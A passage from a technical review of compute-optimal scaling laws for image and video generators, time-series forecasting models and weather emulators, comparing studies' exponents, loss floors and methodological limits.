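| Chimera, images | 0.505 | 0.481 | 0.516 |
| Chimera, images, one learning rate | 0.588 | 0.581 | not given |
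| Chimera, video | 0.564 | 0.555 | 0.544 |
| Image codes, Mao and colleagues | 0.527 | 0.470 | 0.482 |
| Rendering stage, Mao and colleagues | 0.549 | 0.454 | 0.702 |
| Pixel diffusion from scratch, Mao and colleagues | 0.574 | 0.516 | 0.714 |

The careful studies agree on a nearly equal split between model size and data for latent diffusion on images, but not for diffusion on pixels, even though Mao and colleagues tuned the learning rate across model sizes. In their rendering runs, the exponent relating model size to compute is 0.45 with one method and 0.70 with another, so the same runs support both growing the data faster and growing the model faster. Good tuning is necessary for a reliable exponent but does not guarantee one.

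The instability also affects how to divide the compute budget when training has two stages. Mao and colleagues could not add the two losses, because one measures how well the model predicts codes and the other how well it removes noise. They instead used the envelope fits to find the compute at which each model size is best in each stage, then matched the stages by size. This put about 60 percent of the budget into learning the codes and 40 percent into rendering. The ratio was nearly constant for models above 260 million parameters, and they left out smaller models because their results were noisy. They do not claim that this division is optimal.

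### Video

Yin's group, whose video surface accurately predicted the loss of much larger models, also found that video models were more sensitive than language models to learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per training step), and fitted a rule for setting both. Later work has mostly extended their results rather than correcting them. Ge and colleagues trained 30 Chimera models on low-resolution five-second clips, using the same 29 sizes as for images, and found that model size should grow as compute to the power 0.54 to 0.56. They suggest that video models benefit more from extra parameters than image models do because they have to represent motion and camera movement as well as appearance.

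The evidence for this tilt is weaker than the agreement between methods suggests. Ge and colleagues repeated the parametric fit on random subsets of the runs, and 80 percent of the results fell between 0.47 and 0.80, which includes an equal split. The amount of data varied only fivefold between the final checkpoints. The tilt also depends on the largest budgets, and at some budgets the best model was the smallest or largest tested. At one billion parameters, the image and video surfaces give the same optimum of 83 tokens per parameter, so a difference in growth would matter mainly for much larger models.

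Training on images and video together also requires choosing the ratio between them. Ge and colleagues varied the ratio of images to clips from 1:1 to 5:1 at eight compute budgets between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOPs. The best ratio for the image loss fell from about 4:1 to about 3:1 as compute grew. For the video loss it was always 1:1, the lowest ratio they tried, so the optimum may include even more video. Near the optimum, the image loss depended much more on model size than on the mixture.

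### Higher resolution

Findings about image resolution also appear to conflict. Chickering and colleagues trained Abra models with 120, 250 and 500 million parameters at four resolutions and found that larger images require more tokens per parameter. Yan and colleagues concluded that at higher resolution, model size must grow much faster than data.

Part of the answer is the difference between tokens and images. The last column shows Abra's best ratio divided by the number of tokens in an image.

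| Picture size in pixels | Tokens per picture | Best tokens per parameter | Pictures per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 by 256 | 256 | 165 | 0.64 |
| 384 by 384 | 576 | 202 | 0.35 |
| 512 by 512 | 1,024 | 235 | 0.23 |
| 768 by 768 | 2,304 | 247 | 0.11 |

From the smallest images to the largest, the best number of tokens per parameter rises by half, so training uses more compute, while the number of images falls by a factor of six. The upward trend is more credible than the individual ratios, which are approximate. With only three models, the team had to assume that model size and data grow at equal rates. The ratio of 235 at 512 pixels is also well above the 199 from the full set of models at that resolution, a gap as large as the increase in the ratio from 384 to 512 pixels.

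Abra's result concerns the best ratio at a given budget, while the claim by Yan and colleagues concerns how that ratio changes as the budget grows. This difference explains their claim. Counting images does not, because the claim is about exponents, and dividing every token count by the same number of pixels leaves an exponent unchanged. Extending their published projections of model size back to 10^20 FLOPs, close to the budgets they tested, provides a check and gives the ratios below. These ratios come from two measures other than the loss: the accuracy of a classifier that uses the network's features, and the quality of pictures whose lower half the model had to complete.

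| Picture size in pixels | Exponent for model size (accuracy / completion) | Tokens per parameter at 10^20 FLOPs | Tokens per parameter at 10^22 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 | 0.46 / 0.45 | 140 / 660 | 220 / 1,070 |
| 32 by 32 | 0.53 / 0.48 | 200 / 1,120 | 145 / 1,380 |
| 64 by 64 | 0.66 / 0.57 | 480 / 1,730 | 110 / 860 |

At 10^20 FLOPs, the best number of tokens per parameter rises with resolution on both measures, while the number of images per parameter falls. Abra shows the same trends. At 10^22 FLOPs, the largest images have the fewest tokens per parameter, because their exponent for model size is the highest. But 10^22 is nearly 30 times the largest budget in the study, so this reversal is an extrapolation. The results of the two studies agree where both have measurements.

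It is unclear whether the exponent rises with resolution. Chickering and colleagues assumed an exponent of one half at every resolution, so Abra can't settle the question. Yan and colleagues measured the exponent at three resolutions, but they used one learning rate for every model size. In Chimera, using one learning rate raised the measured exponent by 0.08 to 0.10, and nobody knows whether the error would be larger for longer sequences. An error of that size is too small to explain a rise from 0.46 to 0.66, but it could account for most of the rise from 0.45 to 0.57.

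### What the studies held fixed

All four 2026 studies used the optimiser Adam or its close variant AdamW. Chickering and colleagues cite evidence from language models that newer optimisers lower the loss without changing the best number of tokens per parameter. Ge and colleagues tried one of these, Muon, on Chimera, and its loss was consistently higher than AdamW's except early in training. They suspect that Muon spreads its updates over many directions, while denoising depends on a few stable ones. Language-model results for Muon may therefore not apply to image generators.

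The Abra, Chimera and *Know, Then Draw* runs kept the learning rate constant after a brief warm-up, so that every checkpoint could count as a finished run. Language-model developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which reduces the final loss. If the reduction in loss differs between small and large models, the best split of compute between model size and data would shift, and none of the three fits would show it.

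All Abra models used the same image and caption encoders, and Chickering and colleagues expect a different image encoder to change the scaling law. For images of about 256 by 256 pixels, the optimum was 165 image tokens per parameter for Abra and about 85 for Chimera. For the pixel diffusion models of Mao and colleagues, which have no encoder, it was 58 to 107 at 10^20 FLOPs, including caption tokens. Comparing these studies cannot isolate the encoder's effect, because the models also differ in design, data and parameter counting. Retraining one model family with two different image encoders would show how much of the tenfold difference between text and images comes from the images themselves and how much from their compression.

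Repeated data could make Abra's exponent for model size too high. By the end of its run, the largest model had seen each of the 100 million training images nearly eight times. At a fixed compute budget, a smaller model processes more images and so repeats them more often. If models learn less from a repeated image than from a new one, smaller models would look worse than they should at large budgets. Chickering and colleagues expect the effect to be small, because diffusion models tolerate repetition much better than language models do. Chimera's results support this, since its image exponents are also close to one half and none of its runs went through the data more than once.

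## Forecasting models and the length of history

A forecasting model's loss, like an image generator's, depends on the model's size and training data, but it also depends on how much of the past the model receives as input. The Chinchilla scaling law leaves out this third factor.

Developers pre-train a time-series foundation model on many series from different fields, then apply it to new series without retraining. A series is a list of measurements in time order, such as hourly electricity use. The model receives a window of past values and predicts the next ones, usually as a probability distribution. Most of these models are Transformers. Some treat each number as a token, while others group consecutive numbers, often 32, into a patch that serves as one token.

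### Noise, short series and sampling rates

Time-series datasets are more mixed than text datasets. For *Scaling-laws for Large Time-series Models* (2024), Edwards, Alvey and colleagues gathered 8.1 billion data points in 30 million series. Simulated energy use in buildings supplied 31 percent of the points, audio recordings 24 percent, climate data 19 percent and road traffic 18 percent. Their models took 256 points at a time as input. That window covers a hundredth of a second of speech, 11 days of hourly traffic or 64 years of quarterly tourism figures, though the quarterly tourism series average only about 100 points. A daily cycle repeats every 24 points in hourly data and every 96 points in quarter-hourly data, and the model has to infer the time scale from the numbers alone.

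The number of data points is also a poor measure of information, because a single number usually carries less meaning than a word and neighbouring measurements are often nearly identical. For this reason, Edwards and colleagues kept only a random third or quarter of the locations in their global weather archives.

Noise in a time series sets a floor on the forecasting loss. For example, an artificial series might have a variance of 1, with each value equal to 0.3 times the previous one plus fresh random noise. Always guessing the average gives a squared error of 1. Even the best possible forecast has a squared error of 0.91 one step ahead and 0.99 two steps ahead, so almost all of the loss is irreducible, and the floor rises with the distance of the forecast. For a regular daily cycle, the floor may be close to zero. The floor for a collection of series is an average over such cases, so it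 depends on which series the researchers include.

The two main scaling studies from 2024 excluded noisy series. Edwards and colleagues removed very noisy datasets because training was more stable without them, and share prices and trading volumes made up only half a percent of their data. *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) kept only series whose signal had at least 100 times the power of the noise. It counted slow variation as signal and fast variation as noise, so the filter could also reject series with rapid but predictable changes. These results therefore apply to fairly predictable series. Noisier data would probably raise the floor, as it did when Han's group added noise to patients' vital signs.

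### Power laws in two studies from 2024

Edwards and colleagues trained Transformers with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters to predict the next value in a series. They adjusted the learning rate to suit the model's size, because a badly chosen rate could make a larger model worse than a smaller one. To measure the effect of the amount of data, they trained a model with 20 million parameters on random fractions of the collection and kept the mix of sources fixed. When the mix changed along with the amount, they saw no clear scaling.

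They fitted a power law without a floor to three measures of error, including the log-likelihood loss used to train the models and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole predicted distribution with the actual outcome.

| Exponent in | Squared error | CRPS | Log-likelihood loss, plus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.042 | 0.036 | 0.151 |
| Training compute | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.101 |
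| Data | 0.062 | 0.027 | 0.188 |

The exponents for squared error are very small. Increasing the parameters tenfold lowers the error by about 9 percent, and halving it would take about 15 million times as many parameters. The fitted formula has no term for irreducible error, which could explain much of this slow improvement. It gives a squared error of about 0.085 at a million parameters and 0.070 at 100 million. If 0.05 of that were noise, the reducible part would fall with an exponent of about 0.12 over this range, nearly three times the reported value. The curves for squared error and CRPS also bent slightly at small model sizes, and Edwards and colleagues fitted only the part beyond the bend.

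The larger exponents for the log-likelihood loss depend on an added constant. A probability density can be greater than 1, so this loss can be negative, which a power law cannot describe. Edwards and colleagues therefore added 2 to every loss, which assumes a floor of −2. They acknowledge that the constant can change the slope. For example, if the loss fell from −1.0 to −1.5 while model size grew a thousandfold, adding 2 would give an exponent of 0.10, but adding 3 would give 0.04.

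Yao and colleagues trained models of about the same sizes on 16.8 billion points and also tested them on series from outside the training collection. The loss followed approximate power laws in model size, compute and data on familiar and unfamiliar series, again without a floor. Doubling the data cut the percentage error to about 97 percent of its previous value on familiar series and 90 percent on unfamiliar ones, which implies exponents of about 0.04 and 0.15. On unfamiliar series, a model needed at least 3 million parameters to beat exponential smoothing, a classical method that averages past values and gives older ones less weight.

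Three benchmarks, including daily births in the United States and Australian electricity demand, did not follow the trend. Models with 10,000 and 1 million parameters failed to capture the repeating pattern, but those with 10 million and 100 million captured it, so the error dropped abruptly. Chronos and Moirai, two published forecasting models with more specialised designs, did better than plain Transformers on familiar series. On unfamiliar series, the plain Transformers beat Chronos and overtook Moirai as the models grew.

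Neither team trained a grid of model sizes and amounts of data, so neither could fit a full loss surface. Yao and colleagues used the ratio of two exponents to advise that data should grow as model size to the power 0.8. The log-likelihood exponents of Edwards and colleagues give the same ratio (0.151 / 0.188). With this ratio and a fixed compute budget, the best model size would grow as compute to the power 0.56, a little faster than the 0.50 for text. Yao and colleagues report a single maximum learning rate for all their models, a choice that raised this exponent in the Chimera image generators. Edwards and colleagues tuned their learning rates. The agreement between the two teams is weak support for a rule, because the squared-error exponents give a ratio of 0.68 and the CRPS exponents give 1.33.

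### Why a longer history can make forecasts worse

Edwards and colleagues fixed the history length at 256 points, and Yao and colleagues left its effect to later work. Other developers had argued since about 2022 that a powerful model should benefit from a longer input. Shi, Ma and colleagues found in *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) that this claim does not hold when training data are limited.

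A simple linear forecaster has one weight for each past value, so a longer history gives it more weights to estimate from noisy examples. With 10,000 independent examples, estimating each weight adds about 0.01 percent to the unavoidable error. A history of 100 steps adds about 1 percent and a history of 1,000 steps about 10 percent, so the extra 900 steps help only if they explain more than 9 percent of the remaining error. With a million examples, the extra steps add less than 0.1 percent.

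Shi and colleagues extend this argument to neural networks. Let d be the number of independent directions in which windows of history differ from one another, which grows with the length of the window. When the data are plentiful but the model is large enough for noise to matter, the part of their loss that depends on history is roughly:

L(d) = a / d^(z−1) + b N d / D

The first term is information that the model misses because its window is too short. The constant z measures how quickly information fades along the ranked directions. The second term is the error from fitting noise, where N is model size, D is the amount of training data, and a and b are constants. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of d:

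d* = ((z − 1) a D / (b N))^(1/z)

The best history length, d*, grows with the amount of data, D, and shrinks as the model gets larger. If z is 1.5, ten times the data makes d* about 4.6 times larger. Overlapping windows make the shortage of data worse because windows that start one step apart are almost identical. The number of independent examples is therefore closer to D divided by the history length than to D.

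The experiments used linear, convolutional and Transformer forecasters on standard datasets of electricity, traffic, weather and exchange rates. For each amount of training data there was a best history length, which increased with the amount of data and varied greatly between datasets. On exchange rates, a linear model did best with fewer than 30 steps of history, even with all the training data. On electricity-transformer measurements, it did best with more than 300 steps, even with only 11 percent of the data. In the theory, this difference comes from how quickly information fades, and it did fade faster in the exchange-rate data.

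Shi and colleagues also fitted a floor plus a power law to the loss, and the formula matched their results for both data and network width. There were exceptions, such as a larger convolutional network that overfitted one dataset and made worse forecasts. Each model trained on a single dataset, so the experiments do not show how a foundation model would respond to a longer history.

Under the same theory, when a model is small compared with its training data, the best history length instead grows slowly with model size. A foundation model trained on billions of points, whose weights are now frozen, should be closer to this case.

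### Toto 2.0 and uneven gains from size

Until 2026, no family of large forecasting models improved reliably with every increase in size. In *Toto 2.0*, Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) set out to build one at Datadog, a company that monitors software systems. They trained five Transformers with 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters on a mix of 42.5 percent measurements from Datadog's own systems, such as processor load and request delays, and 57.5 percent synthetic series. They tuned the training settings on a 10-million-parameter model and transferred them to all five sizes, using a method that keeps the best learning rate the same as the network widens.

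The next table gives results on BOOM, Datadog's benchmark of software measurements. The rank is a model's average position among those compared, so lower is better. In the middle column, each patch of 32 values is one token.

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter in training | Average CRPS rank on BOOM |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 26,000 | 7.17 |
| 22 million | 4,800 | 5.53 |
| 313 million | 500 | 4.26 |
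| 1 billion | 150 | 3.96 |
| 2.5 billion | 64 | 3.88 |

Each increase in model size improved the rank on BOOM and on GIFT-Eval, a general benchmark of 97 tasks. On GIFT-Eval, the model with 22 million parameters ranked 26.8, and the three largest ranked 21.4, 21.1 and 20.3. The same was true on TIME, a benchmark of recent data that earlier models are unlikely to have seen, except that the model with 313 million parameters beat the one with a billion on both rank measures.

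These results are good evidence that larger forecasting models can be better, but they do not establish a scaling law. Khwaja and colleagues fitted no formula to the loss, and a model's rank depends on which other models are in the comparison. The gains also shrink with size. Going from 4 million to 22 million parameters improved the BOOM rank by 1.64, while going from 313 million to 2.5 billion improved it by 0.38, although some flattening is inevitable because a rank cannot fall below 1. The three largest models also trained for 50 percent more steps, because they were still improving when the two smallest had stopped. The small models had far more data per parameter than compute-optimal rules for text or images recommend. The results therefore mainly show the effect of size when data are plentiful, and they cannot show how to divide a compute budget.

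Other families have gained less from size. In the comparison by Khwaja and colleagues, larger versions of rival models sometimes did worse than smaller ones. Toto 2.0 with 313 million parameters outranks Timer-S1, which has 8.3 billion parameters and uses 750 million of them for any one input. Some developers have also made their newer models smaller. TimesFM went from 500 million parameters in version 2.0 to about 231 million in version 2.5, and Chronos 2 has 119 million, compared with 205 million for the largest Chronos-Bolt. Better data and design can apparently make up for a good deal of size at this stage.

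Size helped most clearly with very long forecasts. On artificial signals made of three overlapping cycles, the smallest Toto model produced flat or noisy forecasts beyond its training window of 4,096 steps, while the billion-parameter model kept the pattern for 8,192 steps. Even the largest model lost some of the structure at that length, where a properly fitted classical seasonal method would continue the signal cleanly.

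### A law for finished models

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, took the opposite route to a controlled training study. They ran 21 released models on 23 forecasting tasks with different history lengths and forecast distances, 18,768 combinations in all. They averaged the results over tasks and fitted one formula:

log R = 0.966 + 0.0429 log H − 0.362 log L − 0.00185 log N log L + 0.0222 (log L)²

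The logarithms are natural. R is the model's error divided by the error of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the previous season's values, so a value below 1 means the model is more accurate. H is the number of steps to forecast, L is the number of steps of history (not the loss), and N is the number of active parameters in millions.

Model size N appears only in the product log N log L, so a larger model helps more when it has more history. With 2,048 steps of history, log L is 7.62. Making the model a thousand times larger raises log N by 6.91, which changes log R by −0.00185 × 6.91 × 7.62, or −0.097, and so lowers the error by about 9 percent. Doubling the model's size lowers the error by about 1 percent.

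The squared term makes the benefit of history fade. The error stops falling where the derivative with respect to log L is zero:

log L* = (0.362 + 0.00185 log N) / (2 × 0.0222)

For a model with 100 million parameters, log L* is 8.34, so L* is about 4,200 steps. Each tenfold increase in size lengthens this limit by only about 10 percent, which is at least consistent with the slow growth that Shi and colleagues derived for models with plentiful data. The table gives the formula's predictions of R for forecasts of 96 steps.

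| Steps of history | 10 million parameters | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.911 | 0.892 | 0.874 |
| 512 | 0.771 | 0.751 | 0.732 |
| 2,048 | 0.711 | 0.689 | 0.667 |
| 4,096 | 0.705 | 0.681 | 0.657 |
| 8,192 | 0.715 | 0.688 | 0.662 |

For the middle model, increasing the history from 128 to 2,048 steps reduces error by 23 percent. At 2,048 steps, a hundredfold increase in model size, from the first column to the last, reduces error by 6 percent. The rise in error at 8,192 steps is less certain, because only nine of the 21 models accept that much input and only about half the tasks have enough data. Dai and colleagues checked this with eight models and 12 tasks that had complete data at every length. The average gain was 3.5 percent from 1,024 to 2,048 steps and 1.3 percent from 2,048 to 4,096, and it was slightly negative beyond 4,096.

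Current models may stop benefiting from a longer history before they have used all the information in it. Dai and colleagues tested this with artificial series in which each value was either 0.3 or −0.3 times the previous one, plus noise, and the model had to infer the sign from the history. A calculation given the form of the rule identified the sign without error from 1,024 values. With 2,048 values, TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos 2 still differed from the best possible forecast by about 13 percent as much as a forecast that repeats the last value did. A better model could therefore stop benefiting at a different history length, which a law fitted to today's models would not predict.

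To test the formula, Dai and colleagues removed all five Toto 2.0 models, refitted the constants on the other 16, and predicted Toto's results. The average error was 11.5 percent on individual combinations of size, history and forecast distance. After averaging over forecast distances, it was 1.1 percent at 2,048 steps of history and 1.5 percent at 4,096. This is a success, since the refit had only three other families with more than one size, but the range to predict was narrow. The formula predicts a difference of less than 9 percent between the smallest and largest Toto models at 2,048 steps, so a single well-chosen value for all five would miss by only about 3 percent on average.

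A version of the formula without model size predicted almost as well. Its error was 11.8 percent on the Toto results, against 11.5 percent for the full formula, and 10.0 percent on the fitted data, against 10.1 percent. Both differences were within statistical uncertainty. Model size still has a measurable effect, because its coefficient stayed above zero when the team resampled the datasets, but the effect is small compared with the differences between models and tasks.

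Unlike the pre-training laws for text and images, this law relates benchmark error to the properties of finished models, which differ in design, training data, training loss and date. It has no term for training data or compute and no loss floor. It can help a user choose a model and a history length, but it cannot show whether one family's pre-training loss follows a power law or how a developer should divide a compute budget.

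### The case for small models

Some researchers doubt that forecasting needs large models. Li, Chen and Tang (2025), in *Does Scaling Law Apply in Time Series Forecasting?*, built ALinear, which splits a series into a trend and a repeating part and forecasts each with a single layer of weights. With 96 steps of input, it has about 19,000 parameters for a 96-step forecast and 186,000 for a 960-step one. They trained ALinear and ten other models from scratch on seven standard datasets. Nine of the ten were more complex networks, and the tenth, DLinear, is a linear model almost the same size as ALinear. By their count, ALinear had the lowest error in 71 percent of cases, with less than 1 percent of the parameters of the large models. Adding layers to the larger networks brought little improvement.

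The results are more mixed than the headline finding. TimesNet, a larger network, had less than half ALinear's squared error on 48-step road traffic forecasts. The efficiency score proposed with ALinear divides by the logarithm of the parameter count, a weighting that no application requires. A model with 10 million parameters therefore needs 43 percent less error than one with 10,000 to get the same score.

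The main limitation of the ALinear experiment is that it varied model size while the data stayed small and fixed. The Chinchilla scaling law also predicts little benefit from extra parameters when the data term dominates, and the theory by Shi and colleagues predicts that larger models can then do worse. The experiment also fixed the input at 96 steps, which can hide the advantage of a model that uses history well. Shi and colleagues argue that a fair comparison gives each model its own best history length. ALinear's success therefore shows that a large network is often wasteful for a single small dataset, but it does not test the pre-training loss of foundation models.

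Studies that give small models the same history as large ones pose a harder challenge. Dai and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Zongzhe Xu's group, in which simple models trained on the target series performed competitively with foundation models. They also cite Zhang and Gilpin, who found that copying matching segments of the past could rival foundation models on simulated physical systems. Xilin Dai had co-written a paper earlier in 2026 arguing that universal forecasting models rest on a category error.

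Dai and colleagues therefore ran their own test, training two small networks, DLinear and PatchTST, on 1,024 to 8,192 past values of each target series. They gave nine foundation models the same number of past values as input, without training them on the series. The foundation models had lower average errors across the 23 tasks at every history length and forecast distance, although PatchTST narrowed the gap as the history grew.

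A second experiment separated the history used for training from the history given as input. The next table gives the error of 96-step forecasts relative to the seasonal naive forecast, for models trained on 8,192 past values.

| Model | 96 steps of input | 512 steps of input |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear, trained on the series | 1.040 | 0.883 |
| PatchTST, trained on the series | 0.914 | 0.849 |
| TimesFM 2.5, no further training | 1.043 | 0.804 |
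| TimesFM 2.5, trained further on the series | 0.819 | 0.754 |

With only 96 steps of input, TimesFM without further training was worse than the naive forecast, and PatchTST beat it easily. This setting favours PatchTST, which has trained on thousands of earlier values of the series that TimesFM is not given. With 512 steps of input, TimesFM without training on the series was better than PatchTST. When both had trained on the same 8,192 values, TimesFM won at both input lengths, so its pre-training had supplied something useful that PatchTST could not learn from the series alone. The experiment included only one foundation model, so it cannot separate the benefit of size from that of pre-training data.

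## Weather emulators and equation solvers with limited or simulated data

A weather emulator has only one history of the Earth's atmosphere to learn from, while a time-series foundation model can learn from millions of unrelated series. A neural solver for physical equations learns from simulations that someone must first compute. The amount of data D is therefore hard to increase for both emulators and solvers, whereas the Chinchilla surface assumes that a developer can always get more.

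### How emulators and solvers learn

A weather emulator takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts its state a few hours later. In *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) describe the atmosphere by 71 quantities, such as wind, temperature and humidity at 13 pressure levels, on a grid of 721 by 1,440 points, so one snapshot contains about 74 million numbers. Their Transformer groups the grid points into 64,800 patches, which serve as its tokens, and predicts all 71 quantities six hours ahead. The loss is the squared error. A ten-day forecast requires running the network 40 times, feeding each output back in as the next input.

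Most emulators train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physical model. Its hourly record from 1979 to 2016 contains about 333,000 snapshots, or 22 billion patches, compared with the 1.4 trillion tokens in Chinchilla's training data. Researchers cannot collect a second history of the weather, and neighbouring snapshots are nearly identical because weather changes little in an hour. But each snapshot covers the whole planet, with many storms and fronts at once, so the record has more variety than its 38 years suggest.

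A partial differential equation describes how a quantity such as heat or fluid velocity varies over space and time. A conventional program solves it on a grid and starts from scratch for each new problem. A neural operator instead learns the map from the problem (a starting state, a source or a material's properties) to the solution. It trains on problems that a conventional program has already solved, usually with a squared-error loss. Physics-informed networks need no solved examples, because their loss penalises violations of the equation itself.

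In *Towards a Foundation Model for Partial Differential Equations*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) simulated data for their model PROSE-PDE from 20 types of equation in one space dimension. They varied the coefficients within 10 percent of a central value to get 10,240 equations, and gave each one 50 starting states. The resulting 512,000 simulated systems cover only 20 types of equation.

Simulation also changes how a developer should divide a compute budget, because the Chinchilla derivation treats data as free. If every example costs compute to produce and the model sees it once, the condition for the lowest loss becomes:

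αA / N^α = s βB / D^β

Here s is the share of the budget spent on training, and the rest goes to simulation. Setting s = 1 gives the Chinchilla condition. If simulation takes half the budget, the size term should be half as large relative to the data term. With both exponents at 0.3, the best ratio of parameters to examples is then about ten times higher than at s = 1. When simulation takes much of the budget, it is therefore better to train a larger model and use each example more than once.

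### Five weather models on the same record

In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) retrained five published designs at several sizes on ERA5, using four snapshots a day from 1979 to 2020. They scored every model with the same squared-error loss on data from 2021. The experiments took more than 430,000 GPU hours. For each design, they fitted the loss as a power law in the amount of data, without a floor. They also plotted iso-FLOP profiles of loss against the amount of data.

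| Design | Type of network | Sizes tested (million parameters) | Data exponent | Loss at equal compute, from large models with little data to small models with much data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Transformer with local attention | 10–365 | 0.51 | Falls to a minimum |
| AIFS | Transformer on a graph | 23–252 | 0.46 | Mostly still falling |
| Pangu | Transformer with local attention | 259–798 | 0.43 | Depends almost only on data |
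| GraphCast | Graph neural network | 0.4–34 | 0.36 | Mostly still falling |
| SFNO | Fourier operator on a sphere | 4–515 | 0.34 | Falls to a minimum |

Ten times the data cuts Aurora's loss by a factor of 3.2 and SFNO's by a factor of 2.2. Both imply data exponents above the 0.28 in the Chinchilla surface, but they are hard to compare with it because Yu and colleagues define D as the samples processed so far, including repeats. Their exponent therefore describes how fast the loss falls during training. By their conversion for AIFS, 3,000 training steps of 16 samples each are about 40 terabytes. At that rate, the whole training record is about 50 terabytes, so the 100 terabytes at which Aurora had the lowest loss would be about two passes through it.

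The spread of exponents from 0.34 to 0.51 is a problem for the general law. If the structure of the data fixes the exponent, five networks trained on the same weather should have similar exponents, as the different speech and text models of Hestness and colleagues did. Training differences may explain part of the spread, since Pangu used 4 samples per step and the others 16, and learning rates differed between designs. Each design's data exponent also comes from only two model sizes.

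Extra parameters hardly helped Pangu when it trained on 15 terabytes of data, but they helped more at 30 terabytes. Yu and colleagues call this a threshold. A Chinchilla surface would produce the same pattern without a threshold. As the data term shrinks with more data, the size term makes up more of the loss, so a power law fitted to the total loss gets steeper in model size.

### One simple design over a wider range

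Subramanian's team trained a plain Transformer at 15 sizes, from 0.7 million to 457 million parameters, with compute budgets from 6 × 10^16 to 6 × 10^19 FLOPs. They report that Yu's runs stopped at about 10^18 FLOPs. Subramanian's team also matched the learning rate to the model's size, a step that corrected the allocation exponent in language and image models.

Each model needed only one training run. The model trains at a constant learning rate, and near each target budget the program lowers the rate to zero over the last 5 percent of the steps and records the loss. The program then returns to the checkpoint from before the reduction and continues to the next budget. The image studies that kept a constant learning rate throughout never measured this final drop in loss. For a model with 115 million parameters, the method gave a lower loss than a conventional schedule in all nine combinations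 of learning rate and training length. The scaling runs took about 4,000 processor hours, roughly a hundredth of the five-design study's total.

At each of the ten budgets, the team fitted a parabola to loss against model size. The lowest points followed these power laws:

N ∝ C^0.584, D ∝ C^0.431 and L ∝ C^(−0.217)

With ten times the compute, the model should therefore be about 3.8 times as large and train on about 2.7 times as many samples, which cuts the loss by 39 percent. The compute exponent is somewhat higher than the 0.15 to 0.18 for text and for Chimera's image models, although this fit does not include a loss floor.

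The total loss again combines several different scaling laws. When Subramanian and colleagues fitted each of the 71 quantities separately, the compute exponents were 0.39 to 0.43 for pressure and the height of pressure surfaces, about 0.25 for wind and temperature, and 0.19 to 0.21 for moisture. These differences should gradually flatten the curve for the total loss, as with the noise levels of an image generator. But weighting the quantities differently moved the overall exponent only from 0.217 to 0.225.

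### Whether more data beats more parameters

Yu and colleagues advise developers to use additional compute for more data before more parameters, but in the fitted laws above the model grows faster than the data. Both can be right, because the advice concerns the best model size at a given compute budget, while the exponents describe how that size changes as the budget grows.

At 10^18 FLOPs, about where Yu's runs stopped, the law for model size gives an optimum of about 14 million parameters. Every AIFS model was larger than that, and every Pangu model was at least 18 times larger, so, as expected, only more data helped the Pangu models. Among the Transformer-like and Fourier designs, only Aurora and SFNO had versions below 14 million parameters, and they are the two designs with a clear minimum. GraphCast is an exception, since its models were small and most still needed more training, but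 it also uses far more computation per parameter. Most of Yu's models were probably too large for their budgets, and the advice to favour data follows from that. The study reports no fitted allocation exponents that could show whether this advice holds at larger budgets.

Yu and colleagues also point out that the allocation exponents a and b need not add up to one. That sum follows from assuming that C is proportional to N times D, so that doubling the parameters doubles the compute per sample. The assumption can fail in GraphCast and AIFS because their main stack of layers runs on a separate mesh of points, and the compute needed to move data between the mesh and the weather grid doesn't depend on the number of these layers. In AIFS, most of the arithmetic goes into converting between a mesh of 11,000 points and a weather grid of 542,000. By the study's compute formulas, going from 4 to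 16 processing layers at a width of 512 raises the parameter count from 43 million to 81 million but the compute per sample by only about a fifth.

Suppose the cost of a sample grows as N^q. Minimising the Chinchilla surface with C proportional to N^q D then gives:

a = β / (α + qβ) and b = α / (α + qβ)

The exponents now satisfy qa + b = 1, so a researcher who measures a can no longer calculate b as 1 − a. If α and β are equal and q is one half, a and b are both two thirds, and ten times the compute allows 4.6 times the parameters and 4.6 times the data, compared with 3.2 times each under the usual rule. The ratio of a to b is still β / α, so a value of a + b different from one is not a reason to favour data over model size. Subramanian's exponents add up to 1.015, as expected for a Transformer with a small fitting error.

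The two studies also reached different conclusions about network shape. With nearly equal parameter counts, Yu and colleagues found that wide, shallow networks beat narrow, deep ones in all five designs. A GraphCast model with a single processing step beat one with 12. Subramanian's team compared four models of about 150 million parameters at equal compute, and the loss was 0.0074 with 22 layers, 0.0075 with 12 and 0.0086 with 5. They suggest, but did not test, that depth becomes more useful at larger compute budgets. Kaplan and colleagues found that shape hardly mattered for language models, so the parameter count N can stand for the model, but N is a rougher summary of weather models at small compute budgets.

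FLOPs are also only a rough guide to cost. On the same type of processor, Aurora ran at 37 percent of peak speed and GraphCast at 1 percent, so the same number of FLOPs can take very different amounts of time and money.

### When the weather record runs out

At 3 × 10^19 FLOPs, the model closest to the compute optimum has 115 million parameters and makes almost two passes through the training record. According to the fitted exponents, a compute-optimal run makes one full pass at roughly 6 × 10^18 FLOPs, with a model of under 50 million parameters, so any larger compute-optimal run has to repeat data.

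Suppose a model trains repeatedly on U distinct samples, and each pass is worth 80 percent of the pass before. The first six passes are then worth 3.7 passes of fresh data, the next eight add only 1.1, and the total can never exceed 5U samples. With a data exponent of 0.3, the data term therefore cannot fall below 62 percent of its value after one pass, however long the training. This puts an additional floor under the loss, which more distinct samples would lower but more compute would not. A larger model can still reduce the size term, so the optimum shifts towards larger models.

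This shift may have affected the measured exponents. Small models process the most samples at a fixed budget, so they repeat data the most, which makes their losses worse than they would be with fresh data. The exponent of 0.584 for model size may therefore be too high for a field with unlimited data. Subramanian's team could not check this by keeping only runs of less than one pass through the data, because too few budgets then had a visible minimum. The parabolas were also flatter and fitted less well at the two largest budgets (R² of 0.88 and 0.84, against at least 0.95 at the others).

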